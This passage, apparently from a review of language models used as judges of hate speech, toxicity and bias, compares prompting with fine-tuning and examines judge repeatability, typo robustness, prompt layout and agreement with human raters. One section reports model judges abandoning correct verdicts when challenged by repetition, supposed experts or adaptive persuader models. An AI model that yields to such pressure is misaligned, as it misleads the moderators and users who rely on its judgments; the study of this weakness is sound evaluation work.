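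*Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (2025) made a similar comparison in eight languages other than English. The few-shot prompts had one, three or five training examples per label. The table shows macro-F1 for the better of two fine-tuned classifiers and for the best few-shot prompt, on real posts and on translated versions of HateCheck, which had no Turkish version.

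| Language | Real posts, fine-tuned | Real posts, few-shot | HateCheck, fine-tuned | HateCheck, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82.8 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 87.4 |
| Portuguese | 73.2 | 73.7 | 58.9 | 86.6 |
| Hindi | 59.2 | 54.9 | 24.9 | 65.9 |
| Arabic | 70.3 | 67.4 | 25.5 | 71.9 |
| French | 51.6 | 52.2 | 26.6 | 84.4 |
| Italian | 79.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 | 84.2 |
| German | 80.4 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 89.7 |
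| Turkish | 92.7 | 81.8 | no test | no test |

Fine-tuning scored higher than few-shot prompting on real posts in six languages, even though the few-shot scores are the best from many prompts. Few-shot prompting scored higher in every HateCheck comparison, which the paper attributes to better generalization. A simpler explanation for the lowest fine-tuned scores is that the Hindi, Arabic and French classifiers apparently flagged almost nothing, since a classifier that labeled every HateCheck sentence harmless would score about 24 on the English version. Their training data had the smallest shares of hateful posts, between 11% and 23%, whereas most HateCheck sentences are hateful.

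Whether fine-tuning beats prompting also depends on the number of labeled texts. Fine-tuning overtook prompting at around 100 to 200 training texts in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German. In Portuguese, Arabic, French and Italian, prompting still matched or beat one of the two classifiers even when that classifier was trained on 2,000 texts.

Both methods depend on labelled texts that resemble the posts to be classified. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, used 48 random examples to have Llama 3 8B detect toxicity, spam and negative sentiment together. F1 was 88.7% on standard datasets but 79.5% on posts from the social network Mastodon. The Mastodon score rose to 87.5% when the examples came from Mastodon and included reasons for their labels.

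### What the neighbours' labels give away

The main objection to retrieval results is that a model can answer correctly by repeating the most common label among the retrieved examples, without understanding what hate speech is. On political texts, Mishra and colleagues obtained most of the gain from retrieval by taking a simple vote among the examples' labels. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) found that retrieved examples mostly had the right label and that models often repeated the examples' labels. For predictions from tables, *Beyond the Vote* (2026) found that language models did not consistently outperform a vote weighted towards the most similar examples, even with other measures of similarity.

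For abusive language, the closest test is a baseline that Gnadt and colleagues ran on the German tweets. It uses no language model and copies the label of the nearest tweet by word overlap. Its macro-F1 was 0.644, and only Gemma 4 26B consistently did better. The best Gemma prompt caught 74% of the punishable tweets, while the baseline caught only 36%, so Gemma wasn't merely copying the nearest label.

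Even with an equal number of examples per label, closeness can give away the answer. In a weighted vote, each label's score is

score(*y*) = sum of similarity(text, example) over the examples labelled *y*.

Suppose the four hateful examples each have a similarity of 0.95 to the new text and the four harmless ones 0.80. A simple vote is tied at four to four, but weighting each vote by similarity gives "hateful" a win of 3.8 to 3.2. HateCheck's templates produce many such near-copies, which could account for much of the gain in Bateni's bottom row. The thesis doesn't report how well a weighted vote would have done. The German experiment also fixed the number of examples per label, but it used real tweets, which don't come from templates, and that may be why retrieval helped so little there.

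Moderators may not mind if a judge just copies the labels of similar past posts, since consistency is one of their goals. This becomes a problem when no past post is similar enough, as with a new insult or a new target, or when the old label was wrong. Models also don't always follow the labels they are shown. Kim and Lee describe the post "I have even less sympathy for refugees now", which the dataset labels as hate. The prompt included another post about refugees labeled "hate", yet the model called the new one a personal opinion.

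Researchers could separate copying from judgment by reporting a weighted vote of the retrieved examples' labels next to the model's score and looking at the texts where the vote is wrong. On HateCheck, they could also remove every sentence of the type under test from the example bank, such as all denials of hatred when the new text is "I don't hate women". A model that had only been copying the labels of the most similar examples would then do much worse.

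## Bias rating scales and the stability of their scores

Researchers who compare language models often want to know how biased an output is, and a yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a mild stereotype from an open insult. They therefore have a model judge rate the output on a numbered scale. The prompt describes the points on the scale, and these descriptions serve as its definition of bias.

### A scale from "no bias" to "extreme bias"

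Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, used a scale with these levels, paraphrased here:

| Score | Level | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No bias | Entirely neutral |
| 1 | Slight | Mentions a stereotype or assumption without reinforcing it |
| 2 | Mild | Tends to reinforce some stereotypes |
| 3 | Moderate | Clearly biased, often with generalizations about a group |
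| 4–5 | Extreme | Explicit, derogatory or strongly stereotyped |

The judge writes a short explanation and then gives a score. Scores 4 and 5 have the same description, so the prompt gives no rule for choosing between them.

The scale comes from Kumar, Sahay and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Biases*, who worded it for gender bias only. They had a model write provocative statements about men or women and then swap the genders to make a second version of each. Six models replied to both versions of about 500 statements, and GPT-4o scored every reply. The main measure was

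gap = average over all pairs of |score for the male version − score for the female version|.

The paper describes the gap only as a "difference", but the published numbers make sense only if it is an average of absolute differences. Llama 2 7B averaged 0.71 on the male versions and 0.82 on the female versions, a difference of 0.11, but its reported gap was 0.69.

In one pair, Llama 2 7B objected to the claim that boys are naturally more inclined towards science than girls, and its reply scored 0. When the claim favoured girls, it wrote sentences supporting it, and that reply scored 3. A sentiment analyser rated both replies as almost equally positive (0.990 and 0.995), so its ratings didn't reflect the difference. The gap in bias scores can also fail to show bias, since a model whose replies all scored 3 would have a gap of zero.

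Kumar and colleagues report that ranking the six models by the gap gave the same order as ranking them by how often crowd workers judged that the two replies conveyed different ideas. But the workers' figures for three of the models were 9.1%, 9.3% and 9.6%, on roughly 100 pairs each, so those models differed by less than one pair. The workers barely agreed when they rated single replies, with a kappa of 0.01 to 0.20. Llama Guard 2, a specialized moderation model, did worse than GPT-4o and failed to flag biased replies even after the researchers added gender bias to the hate category in its prompt.

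Rajwal and colleagues removed the references to gender and used the scale on the explanations that five small models gave for their answers to BBQ questions. They compared the judge, an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model, with other ways of detecting bias in an explanation:

| Method | How it detects bias | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | Scores the explanation on the scale | 0.84 |
| BRAIN | Checks whether the explanation leads the model to the same answer as the original context, and whether that answer is biased | 0.81 |
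| Classifier confidence | Checks how confidently a small classifier predicts a biased answer from the explanation | 0.48 |
| Text similarity | Checks how closely the explanation resembles the context and answer | 0.47 |

Llama 3 70B produced the labels treated as correct, so 0.84 measures agreement between two language models. Llama had to decide whether the explanation was biased without being given a definition of bias, so its labels reflect the concept of bias it already had. The judge narrowly outperformed BRAIN, but each of its runs took about 36 hours on two graphics processors, compared with eight hours on one for BRAIN.

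To compare the judge with yes-or-no labels, the researchers counted every score above 0 as biased, including a score of 1, which is for text that mentions a stereotype without reinforcing it. An explanation such as "some people assume the woman is the secretary, but the text doesn't say so" could then count as biased. Counting only scores of 2 or more as biased would fit the scale's descriptions better.

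### Repeatability and validity

A judge is repeatable if it gives the same score when it rates the same text again. Its scores are valid if they measure what the scale describes. Suppose two judges each rate three replies three times:

| Reply | Correct score | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the time of a train | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Mentions a stereotype in order to reject it | 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 1 |
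| Makes a sweeping claim about women | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 2 |

Judge A gives each reply the same score every time, but its score for the second reply is wrong, perhaps because it responds to the stereotype and doesn't account for the rejection of it. Judge B's scores vary for every reply, but its most frequent score for each one is correct.

The average squared error of a judge's scores for one text has two parts:

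average of (score − correct score)² = (average score − correct score)² + variance of the scores.

For the second reply, this gives 4 + 0 = 4 for Judge A and 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33 for Judge B. Averaging over many runs removes the effect of the variance, which is the second term, but leaves the first term unchanged, so more runs would help only Judge B.

### Typos and missing punctuation

A judge can also give the same verdict every time on clean text, yet change it when a few words are misspelled. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,822 short texts written by Llama 3.1 8B. Each text answered a question that invites a stereotype. In one example, two named employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. Four judges decided whether each text favoured the first person, the second person or neither. This is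 a three-way choice rather than a rating, but a judge using a bias scale also has to distinguish neutral text from slanted text.

The researchers then corrupted the texts and had the judges decide again. At a moderate setting, typos altered 27% of the words, close to the share of nonstandard spellings in real text messages. A combined setting also added informal spellings and fillers such as "lol" and left out punctuation. Ryu and colleagues consider it the closest to real posts, but it altered 47% of the words, which seems high.

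In the table, "added" counts texts that a judge called neutral when clean but not when corrupted, and "removed" counts the reverse. The percentages also include switches from one person to the other.

| Judge | Verdicts changed, typos | Added / removed | Verdicts changed, combined | Added / removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.2% | 31 / 9 | 1.8% | 36 / 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 / 24 | 2.1% | 28 / 38 |
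| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% | 112 / 20 | 6.3% | 178 / 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 240 / 2 | 12.3% | 288 / 0 |

When typos were added, Llama found a stance in about 11% of the texts it had called neutral. Combined noise raised the share of texts that it judged to favour someone from 45% to 52%. A researcher who used Llama to compare a forum with many typos to edited news articles could therefore find more slant on the forum even if there was none. GPT-5.4's judgments changed about equally in both directions, so the share it judged to favour someone hardly changed.

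For Llama, combined noise added more stances than it removed on 41 of the 42 questions the texts are based on, with a tie on the other, so the result doesn't come from a few odd questions. Repeating the test with three other random sets of errors gave 253 to 288 added stances and three or four removed.

Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand a whole text to call it neutral, while a surviving fragment can be enough to suggest a side. Their data also suggest that noise may simply have made Llama default to an answer it already tended to give. On clean texts, it chose the second-named person twice as often as the first, and 258 of the 288 stances it added on noisy texts favoured the second-named person. Swapping the order of the two names would have tested this explanation.

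"Fabricated bias" is also a strong term for these changes. The experiment shows that the judge reported a stance it had not reported before, but no one checked whether the first verdict was right. In four of the seven categories, including disability and age, the names don't indicate which person the stereotype would target, so choosing one is a guess that may have nothing to do with the stereotype.

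### Repetition and pressure

In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta gave nine judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI 100 borderline texts from ToxiGen. Every prompt contained the same toxicity policy, which lists seven kinds of toxic content, including positive stereotypes, and makes exceptions for academic discussion and for quotation in analysis. The judges had to answer "toxic" or "not toxic" in one format and give a score from 1 to 5 in the other, using a scale that described each point. A 3, for example, is for text that a reasonable reviewer could classify either way.

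The researchers added 64 random characters to the prompt and told the judge to ignore them. They didn't reword the policy, because a small change in wording can change what a policy prohibits. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the baseline variation in scores that paraphrasing alone would cause.

They also challenged the judges' verdicts for up to ten turns. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed, averaged over the nine judges.

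| Test | Two labels | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, ten times | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Random characters added, ten times | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| Arguments for both sides, in swapped order | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| "Are you sure?" | 18.8% | 10.2% |
| A counterargument | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| An argument from a supposed expert | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Arguments from three supposed reviewers | 25.1% | 19.3% |
| A mixture of these four challenges | 22.1% | 15.9% |
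| A model that adapts its arguments | 68.6% | 62.4% |

The five-point scale looks more stable partly because a change counted only if the score moved by at least two points. A judge whose score for a post varied between 3 and 4 would count as stable, even though a platform that removes posts scoring 4 or higher would delete that post only some of the time.

The last row overstates how easily the judges were persuaded, because it counts a verdict as changed if at least one of three persuader models succeeded. Across all six datasets, the rate for a single persuader after ten turns was 54.5% with two labels and 44.5% with a five-point scale. The other rates are probably too high as well, because the texts were chosen for being borderline. On a safety dataset, the share of verdicts changed by the first five kinds of pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower in an ordinary sample than in a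 borderline one.

Most changes made the verdicts worse. Across the five datasets with correct labels, 56% to 63% of the changes under the first five kinds of pressure moved away from the label, as did 70% under the adaptive persuader. But the challenges nearly always opposed the judge's first verdict, so a judge that was mostly right at first had more right verdicts than wrong ones to change. If a judge is right about 75 of 100 texts and changes its verdicts at random, 75% of the changes will be for the worse. A figure of 60% would mean that this judge changed wrong verdicts at about twice the rate of right ones, even though its accuracy still fell. On ToxiGen's five-point scale, however, 58% of the changes caused by the three supposed reviewers moved towards the label.

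Repeatability didn't predict how often a judge kept its verdicts under pressure. Across all datasets, Claude 4.6 Opus was the most repeatable of the nine judges, changing only 1.1% of its verdicts when given the same prompt again, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Grok 4.1 Reasoning was the least repeatable, changing 11.7%, yet on ToxiGen it kept 92% of its two-label verdicts under pressure, more than any other judge. The version of Grok 4.1 without reasoning kept only 57%.

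Disagreement between the nine judges before any pressure was a better predictor of changed verdicts. The more evenly they split on a ToxiGen text, the more often their verdicts on it changed later, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.9 in magnitude. A moderation team can therefore have several models judge each post and send the posts they disagree on to a person. Pressure matters less for a judge that answers once and never sees a reply, but it becomes relevant if users can appeal to the judge and argue their case.

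### Question order, batching and confidence

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested three choices about prompt layout on 3,000 tweets. Seven models labelled each tweet for offensive language and for hate speech. The prompts asked about the two separately, offensive language first or hate speech first. They contained one tweet or six, and they either did or didn't ask for a confidence score. The researchers ran each of the 12 resulting designs three times, using the same definitions throughout.

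The median kappa between a model's labels was 0.91 when it repeated the same design and 0.76 when the design changed. The average effects of the design choices on hate speech labels were small, between −1.0 and +2.3 percentage points, because large effects in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The table gives the estimated share of tweets labelled hate speech with separate questions, one tweet per prompt and no confidence score, followed by the change in percentage points from each design choice.

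| Model | Starting share | Offensive language first | Hate speech first | Confidence requested | Six tweets per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 43.4% | −5.5 | −3.3 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | +1.4 | +0.4 | −1.5 | +3.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 24.2% | +11.7 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +8.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 34.0% | −2.6 | +2.3 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.2% | −1.4 | −8.8 | −12.3 | +11.0 |
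| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.5% | +4.9 | +0.1 | +1.0 | −4.2 |
| Llama 4 | 34.9% | +7.5 | +3.8 | +2.7 | −0.8 |

The order of the two questions alone made a difference of 11.3 points for Mistral Large 3, but only one point for GPT-5.4, the steadiest of the seven models. Because the effects vary so much, a team can't correct its figures by subtracting a standard amount for a factor such as batching.

Batching lowered the share of tweets flagged as offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Much of that drop comes from Llama 3.1 8B, whose share fell by 20 points, while the average drop for the other six models was about 3.5. Batching is attractive because it cut costs by about 76%.

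The batching effect may not come from batching alone. In the sample prompts that Reiter and colleagues published, the single-tweet prompt illustrates the answer format with an offensive tweet that isn't hate speech, and the six-tweet prompt adds a second example, labelled as hate speech. If the other prompts followed the same pattern, part of the change came from the extra example.

Estimates of how common hate speech is depend heavily on the choice of model and design. With 3,000 tweets, sampling error alone gives a margin of about ±1.7 percentage points. Adding the variation between runs, designs and models increases the margin to ±17.7 points. Labelling more tweets with the same prompt would reduce only the sampling error. Layout also affects human raters, but less. In an earlier study of the same tweets, the share they labelled hate speech had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across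 five layouts. For the models, it was 5.1 points across the six designs that didn't ask for confidence.

Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence scores can't replace a comparison of designs. That is right for estimating a total, especially since asking for confidence changed the labels and batching lowered the scores. But their results suggest that low confidence can still help a team choose which individual tweets to check by hand. When a tweet whose hate speech label from GPT-5.4 changed between designs was paired with one whose label didn't, the first had the lower average confidence 93% of the time. For the other models the figure was between 68% and 87%, compared with 50% by chance.

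### Which check finds which fault

Reiter and colleagues borrow four terms from survey research. Reliability is agreement between runs of the same design, sensitivity is change between reasonable designs, performance is agreement with a human benchmark, and validity is whether the labels capture the intended concept. Their experiment measures reliability and sensitivity and uses human labels as a reference for performance, but it doesn't test validity.

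| Check | Fault it can find | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same prompt again | Random variation | A mistake that the judge repeats |
| Add typos to the text or random characters to the prompt | Dependence on irrelevant details | A mistake that it makes on clean text too |
| Reword the definition but keep its rules | Dependence on phrasing | A rule that it ignores in every wording |
| Change the question order or batch size | Dependence on layout | A mistake common to all layouts |
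| Challenge the verdict | Giving in to pressure | A mistake that it defends |
| Change something that the definition treats as relevant | A rule that it doesn't apply | Mistakes about other rules |
| Compare with carefully checked labels | Consistently wrong scores | Mistakes that the labels share |

A judge that gave every text a 0 would pass the first five checks but fail the sixth, where the score should change. Halterman and Keith's elephant test, which adds an exception to a codebook and a matching remark to the text, works this way. For a bias scale, a researcher could write four versions of one reply that differ only in how they treat a stereotype: one leaves it out, one mentions it and rejects it, one hints that it is true, and one states it as fact. According to the scale's written descriptions, they should score about 0, 1, 2 and 3. Judge A, which gave a 3 to a rejected stereotype,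 would fail on the second version.

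## Agreement between model judges and human raters

Human labels work best for checking a model judge when people agree on them, and people often disagree about biased or unsafe text. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) reports how well single raters agreed with the combined verdict of all the raters in a benchmark called JUDGE-BENCH. The kappa was only 0.27 on DICES-990 and 0.32 on DICES-350, two sets of chatbot conversations rated for safety. A model judge with a kappa of 0.3 on these sets would match the group about as well as a single rater does, even though a perfect score is 1.

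If a model and a human rater are both scored against a group's verdict, a fair comparison has to leave that rater out of the group. Otherwise, the verdict includes the rater's own rating but not the model's, which gives the rater an advantage, especially when there are only three raters.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison between model judges and human raters into a statistical test. It needs at least three people who have all labelled the same 50 to 100 texts.

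1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each text, find the share of the remaining raters who chose the model's label and the share who chose the left-out rater's label.
3. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as the rater's, and give the rater a point if the reverse is true. In a tie, both get a point.
4. Average the points over all texts.
5. Test whether the model's average is significantly higher than the rater's average minus a margin, ε.
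6. Repeat this for every rater. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

Suppose rater A calls a post hateful, while raters B and C and the model call it harmless. With A left out, the model matches both remaining raters and A matches neither, so only the model gets a point. With B left out, the remaining raters disagree, so the model and B each match one of them and tie.

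Over 100 posts, the results might look like this:

| Left-out rater | Model closer to the other two | Rater closer | Tie | Model's average | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| C | 14 | 10 | 76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The test statistic for each rater is

t = (rater's average − model's average − ε) / (*s* / √*n*),

where *n* is the number of texts and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference in points. With ε = 0.1, t is −3.4 for A, −1.5 for B and −2.9 for C. Only the results for A and C are significant, so the model wins against two of the three raters and passes.

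The margin reflects how much cheaper the model is than a person. In the first version of the paper, Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. The choice of margin largely decides whether a model passes. When they varied it for four models on ten datasets, none about hate speech, nearly every model passed at margins above 0.3 and failed at margins below 0.05. Passing therefore means that the model is good enough at a given price, which is a weaker claim than being as good as a person.

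Rare labels cause a more serious problem for moderators. Suppose all three raters flag the same 4 posts out of 100, each rater alone flags another 4, and nobody flags the other 84. A judge that labels every post harmless does worse than each rater on the 4 shared posts but better on the 4 that only that rater flagged, so its average equals each rater's. With ε = 0.1, it therefore wins against all three raters even though it finds no hate.

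A similar result appeared with real ratings from SummEval, a dataset of rated summaries, where people gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral 7B also gave mostly top scores and passed the test for that quality. It had the highest average points of six models over the whole dataset, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

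### Raters who change from text to text

Crowd workers often label a few texts and leave, so no fixed group of raters labels the whole sample. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to this situation in *AltRA-Test*. They draw a random sample of texts and three human labels for each, then replace one of the three with the model's label. They compare agreement in the all-human panel with agreement in the panel that includes the model, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that allows for any number of raters. They repeat the procedure 300 times.

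The allowed loss grows with the raters' own disagreement:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel).

A model passes if the mixed panel's alpha plus the margin exceeds the human panel's alpha in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The judge that calls every post harmless fails this version of the test, which allows alpha to fall by only 0.05. In the example with 4 shared flags, any two people disagree on 8% of the posts, and so do a person and the judge. Raw agreement is therefore the same with or without the judge on the panel. But alpha falls from about 0.46 to 0.21 when the judge is included, because that panel flags fewer posts and would agree more often by chance.

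Omar and colleagues checked the test on a set of images with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test is less informative when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when the human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. DICES-350, with an alpha of 0.20, barely meets that threshold.

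### Scores that cannot be ranked

A model can meet the human standard on one dataset with a lower score than the one that fails on another. With a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, a mixed panel containing GPT-5.6 Terra had an alpha of 0.16 on DICES-350, above the minimum acceptable value of 0.12. On ConvAbuse, a dataset of abuse aimed at chatbots, the panel's alpha was 0.68, below the minimum of about 0.69. The minimum is higher for ConvAbuse because people agree much more about it (0.72).

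Percentage agreement has the same problem, and it also depends on how common each label is. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) used a model judge to check whether models gave equally good advice to people of different Indian castes, religions, regions and tribes. For each request, the judge saw two answers written for different groups and chose the better one. If the judge and a person agreed on 90% of such choices, and each picked the first answer half the time, kappa would be 0.80. If they instead labeled posts, agreed on 90% of them and each flagged 5%, kappa would be slightly negative, because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement.

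Two studies may also use different human standards. Agreement with a majority label is usually higher than agreement with one person, because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes. The measure matters too, since a correlation can be perfect even if the judge scores every text one point too high. A figure of 0.6 from one study and 0.7 from another therefore can't show which judge is better unless the texts, raters and measure are the same.

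### Results for biased and toxic text

Some of the more favourable evidence comes from model judges that compare answers side by side. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, generated questions in versions that differ only in the user's sex, race or religion. In one question, a startup founder asks for an email proposing how to divide the company among three people. Grok 4 proposed giving the founder 40% in the male version and an equal share in the female version.

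The judge, GPT-5 mini, read three answers to each version and scored the strength of the bias from 1 to 5. It also assessed whether mentioning bias was relevant to the question, whether the answers openly acknowledged the bias, and whether the bias came from a refusal. These extra scores separate answers that discuss a stereotype from those that act on it. Earlier versions of the judge had missed this distinction. In a study with 47 participants, the judge's bias scores correlated well with people's scores, and Staab and colleagues consider the judge's scores a reasonable proxy for human ones.

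This task is easier than judging a single post because the judge sees the answers together and can cite a difference between them, such as 40% versus a third. The set also contains only questions that the judge scored highly and people then approved, so the comparison can't measure how often the judge misses bias in the questions it rejected.

In Omar and colleagues' tests on single texts, replacing a person with Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite raised the panel's alpha on ConvAbuse from 0.72 to 0.73. But with the same step-by-step prompt, six of the eleven judges had averages below the lowest acceptable value. None of the eleven passed on Measuring Hate Speech, the collection of real social media posts that Melis and colleagues used to compare definitions.

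JUDGE-BENCH has some of the worst results for safety judgments. Its prompts used the human raters' instructions where available, and otherwise a description based on the original paper. The table gives Cohen's kappa for four of the models.

| Texts | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x22B | Gemini 1.5 | One person and the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 | not given |
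| DICES-990 | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.16 | −0.12 | 0.27 |
| DICES-350, crowd raters | −0.22 | −0.18 | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| DICES-350, experts | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.03 | not given |

The ToxicChat figures are averages over two qualities that the models judged very differently. GPT-4o's average of 0.49 has a standard deviation of 0.36.

A negative kappa means the model agreed with people less often than expected by chance. Bavaresco and colleagues partly blame safety training, which makes models refuse or explain instead of answering. They replaced unusable answers with random ones, which pulls kappa towards zero, so refusals alone can't explain why nearly every model scored below zero. A mismatch between the question in the prompt and the coding of the human labels could produce this pattern, as could a real difference in what the models and the raters judge unsafe.

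The newer models in Omar and colleagues' study did better on DICES-350. The study's mixed panels had alphas from 0.06 to 0.22, whereas a judge with a kappa of −0.2 would lower a mixed panel's alpha to around zero. The two studies used different prompts and measures, so newer models may not fully explain the difference.

### Bangla hate speech

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. Three graduate students had labeled the comments by majority vote, half as "not hateful" and the rest as one of five kinds of harmful speech. The main prompt named the six labels, gave no examples, and told the model to answer as an annotator with a certain identity, such as a woman, a Muslim or a journalist. The assigned identity shouldn't change a good judge's labels.

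The table shows agreement with the students when the prompt described the annotator as female, and how many labels differed when it described the annotator as not female.

| Model | Kappa | Labels that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.04 | 0.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.24 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.59 | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.60 | 4.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.69 | 0.9% |
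| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 0.73 | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 2.8% |

The identity hardly affected the first two models, but they barely agreed with the students, so ignoring an irrelevant detail is not evidence of good judgment. Hasan and colleagues emphasize that small models often did better than large ones. This holds for Qwen compared with GPT-3.5, but a 70-billion-parameter model has the highest kappa in the table.

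The exact figures call for some caution because the paper reports GPT-4o mini's kappa for the politician identity as 42.1% in the text but 0.598 in the table. Macro-F1 was much lower than kappa for the best models, at 0.44 for Llama 3.3, probably because the models confused the rarer kinds of harmful speech with one another. Accuracy rose when the researchers merged or removed similar labels, most of all when they removed "offensive".

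Hasan and colleagues called a model human-like only if it met criteria that included a kappa and an F1 of at least 85%, and no model qualified. They based their thresholds on a study in which 55 people labelled 100 of the comments. A leave-one-out comparison would show whether a model did worse than one of those 55 people on the same comments, which a fixed threshold does not.

### Texts with several defensible labels

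Liu and Chu (2025), in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, had 12 models label scenarios as biased or unbiased. The scenarios came from four datasets, including BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, and the main prompts contained neither a definition of bias nor any examples. Every scenario counted as biased, so the error measure was simply

misalignment rate = scenarios labelled "unbiased" / all scenarios.

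The average share of biased scenarios that a model called unbiased ranged from 3.0% for DeepSeek-R1 to 33.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Because there were no harmless scenarios, a low rate could reflect either good judgment or a habit of answering "biased", and a judge that called everything biased would have a perfect rate of zero. Qwen 2.5 3B came close to zero on the BBQ scenarios, with 0.1%, but it called 20.3% of the CrowS-Pairs scenarios unbiased.

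Some of the correct labels are also debatable. In one scenario, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the question asks who was uncomfortable with the phone. There is no evidence either way, so the dataset labels either answer as biased. A reasonable person could call "the grandson" unbiased because that guess, though unsupported, goes against the stereotype. The models were most likely to label an answer "unbiased" when it went against the stereotype and the question was not negative. This may show a difference in values, as Liu and Chu interpret it, or only that nobody had told the models the dataset's rule.

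When more than one label is defensible, two good judges can disagree without either being wrong. Girón and colleagues conclude from earlier research that models often judge the same content very differently, and so do not apply one stable concept of hate speech. Liu and Chu found that models from the same family tended to make the same judgments. A team that compares two Qwen models may therefore see more agreement than if it compared unrelated models.

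### Which people a judge agrees with

Both replacement tests favour judges that agree with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categories such as hateful and harmless, the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority's label. If the raters who find a post hateful are mostly from the group it targets, and that group is a minority of the raters, the best judge will call the post harmless. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, models that followed the larger of two groups passed at high rates, while models that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated.

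Omar and colleagues looked for this problem in DICES-350, which records the raters' age, education, gender and race. With each model's best prompt, four models passed when the panels came from the whole pool of raters: the two GPT-5.6 models (Luna and Terra), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. When the test was repeated within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

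A model has 13 chances to fail such a test, so an isolated failure could be bad luck. Three failures in one group look more systematic, but all three models were compared with the same people's ratings, and an unusual set of ratings would affect them all. Repeating the test with new Latinx raters would settle whether the failures are systematic. A failure also doesn't show whether the model missed things these raters considered unsafe or flagged things they considered fine.

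Requiring a judge to pass in every group can reveal that it represents some people badly, but doesn't determine whose view should prevail when groups disagree. For research on the disagreement itself, Omar and colleagues suggest a stricter test in which a judge also fails if it makes the panel agree much more than people do. A judge that fails for this reason would be useful for enforcing one rule, but it would hide the range of opinion being studied.

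Researchers can also measure agreement separately for each group that a text describes. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages and found 1,580 associations between kinds of characters and traits the models gave them unusually often, such as Jewish characters and jobs in finance. About eight people from a panel of 247 in the United Kingdom rated each association on a five-point scale for whether it reinforced harmful stereotypes. The same 23 models then rated the associations using the same instructions.

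The average model rating and the average human rating had a rank correlation of 0.62. The models' ratings were only 0.11 points lower on average, but the difference depended on the subject. Models rated stereotypes about age, religion, income, education, immigration status and several other attributes 0.13 to 0.31 points less harmful than people did, and rated gender stereotypes 0.12 points more harmful.

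These differences are small on a five-point scale but similar across companies. Google's models were more lenient overall and most of OpenAI's were harsher, but after adjusting for this, the models still differed from people on mostly the same subjects. Averaging several companies' judges would therefore leave most of the gap. Education and income were among the attributes involved in most of the harmful associations in the stories, so the judges were too lenient about some of the stereotypes that models produce most often.

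"Too lenient" here means more lenient than one panel of raters, 89.9% of whom were White. Le Jeune and colleagues chose raters from a single country to get a consistent standard, and acknowledge that these raters may miss stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere. A panel with more immigrants or religious people might disagree with the models about different subjects.

The correlation of 0.62 also needs a human baseline. An average over eight people is itself imprecise. If single ratings had a reliability of 0.3, on a scale where 1 means no random variation, the average of eight would have a reliability of

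8 × 0.3 / (1 + 7 × 0.3) = 0.77.

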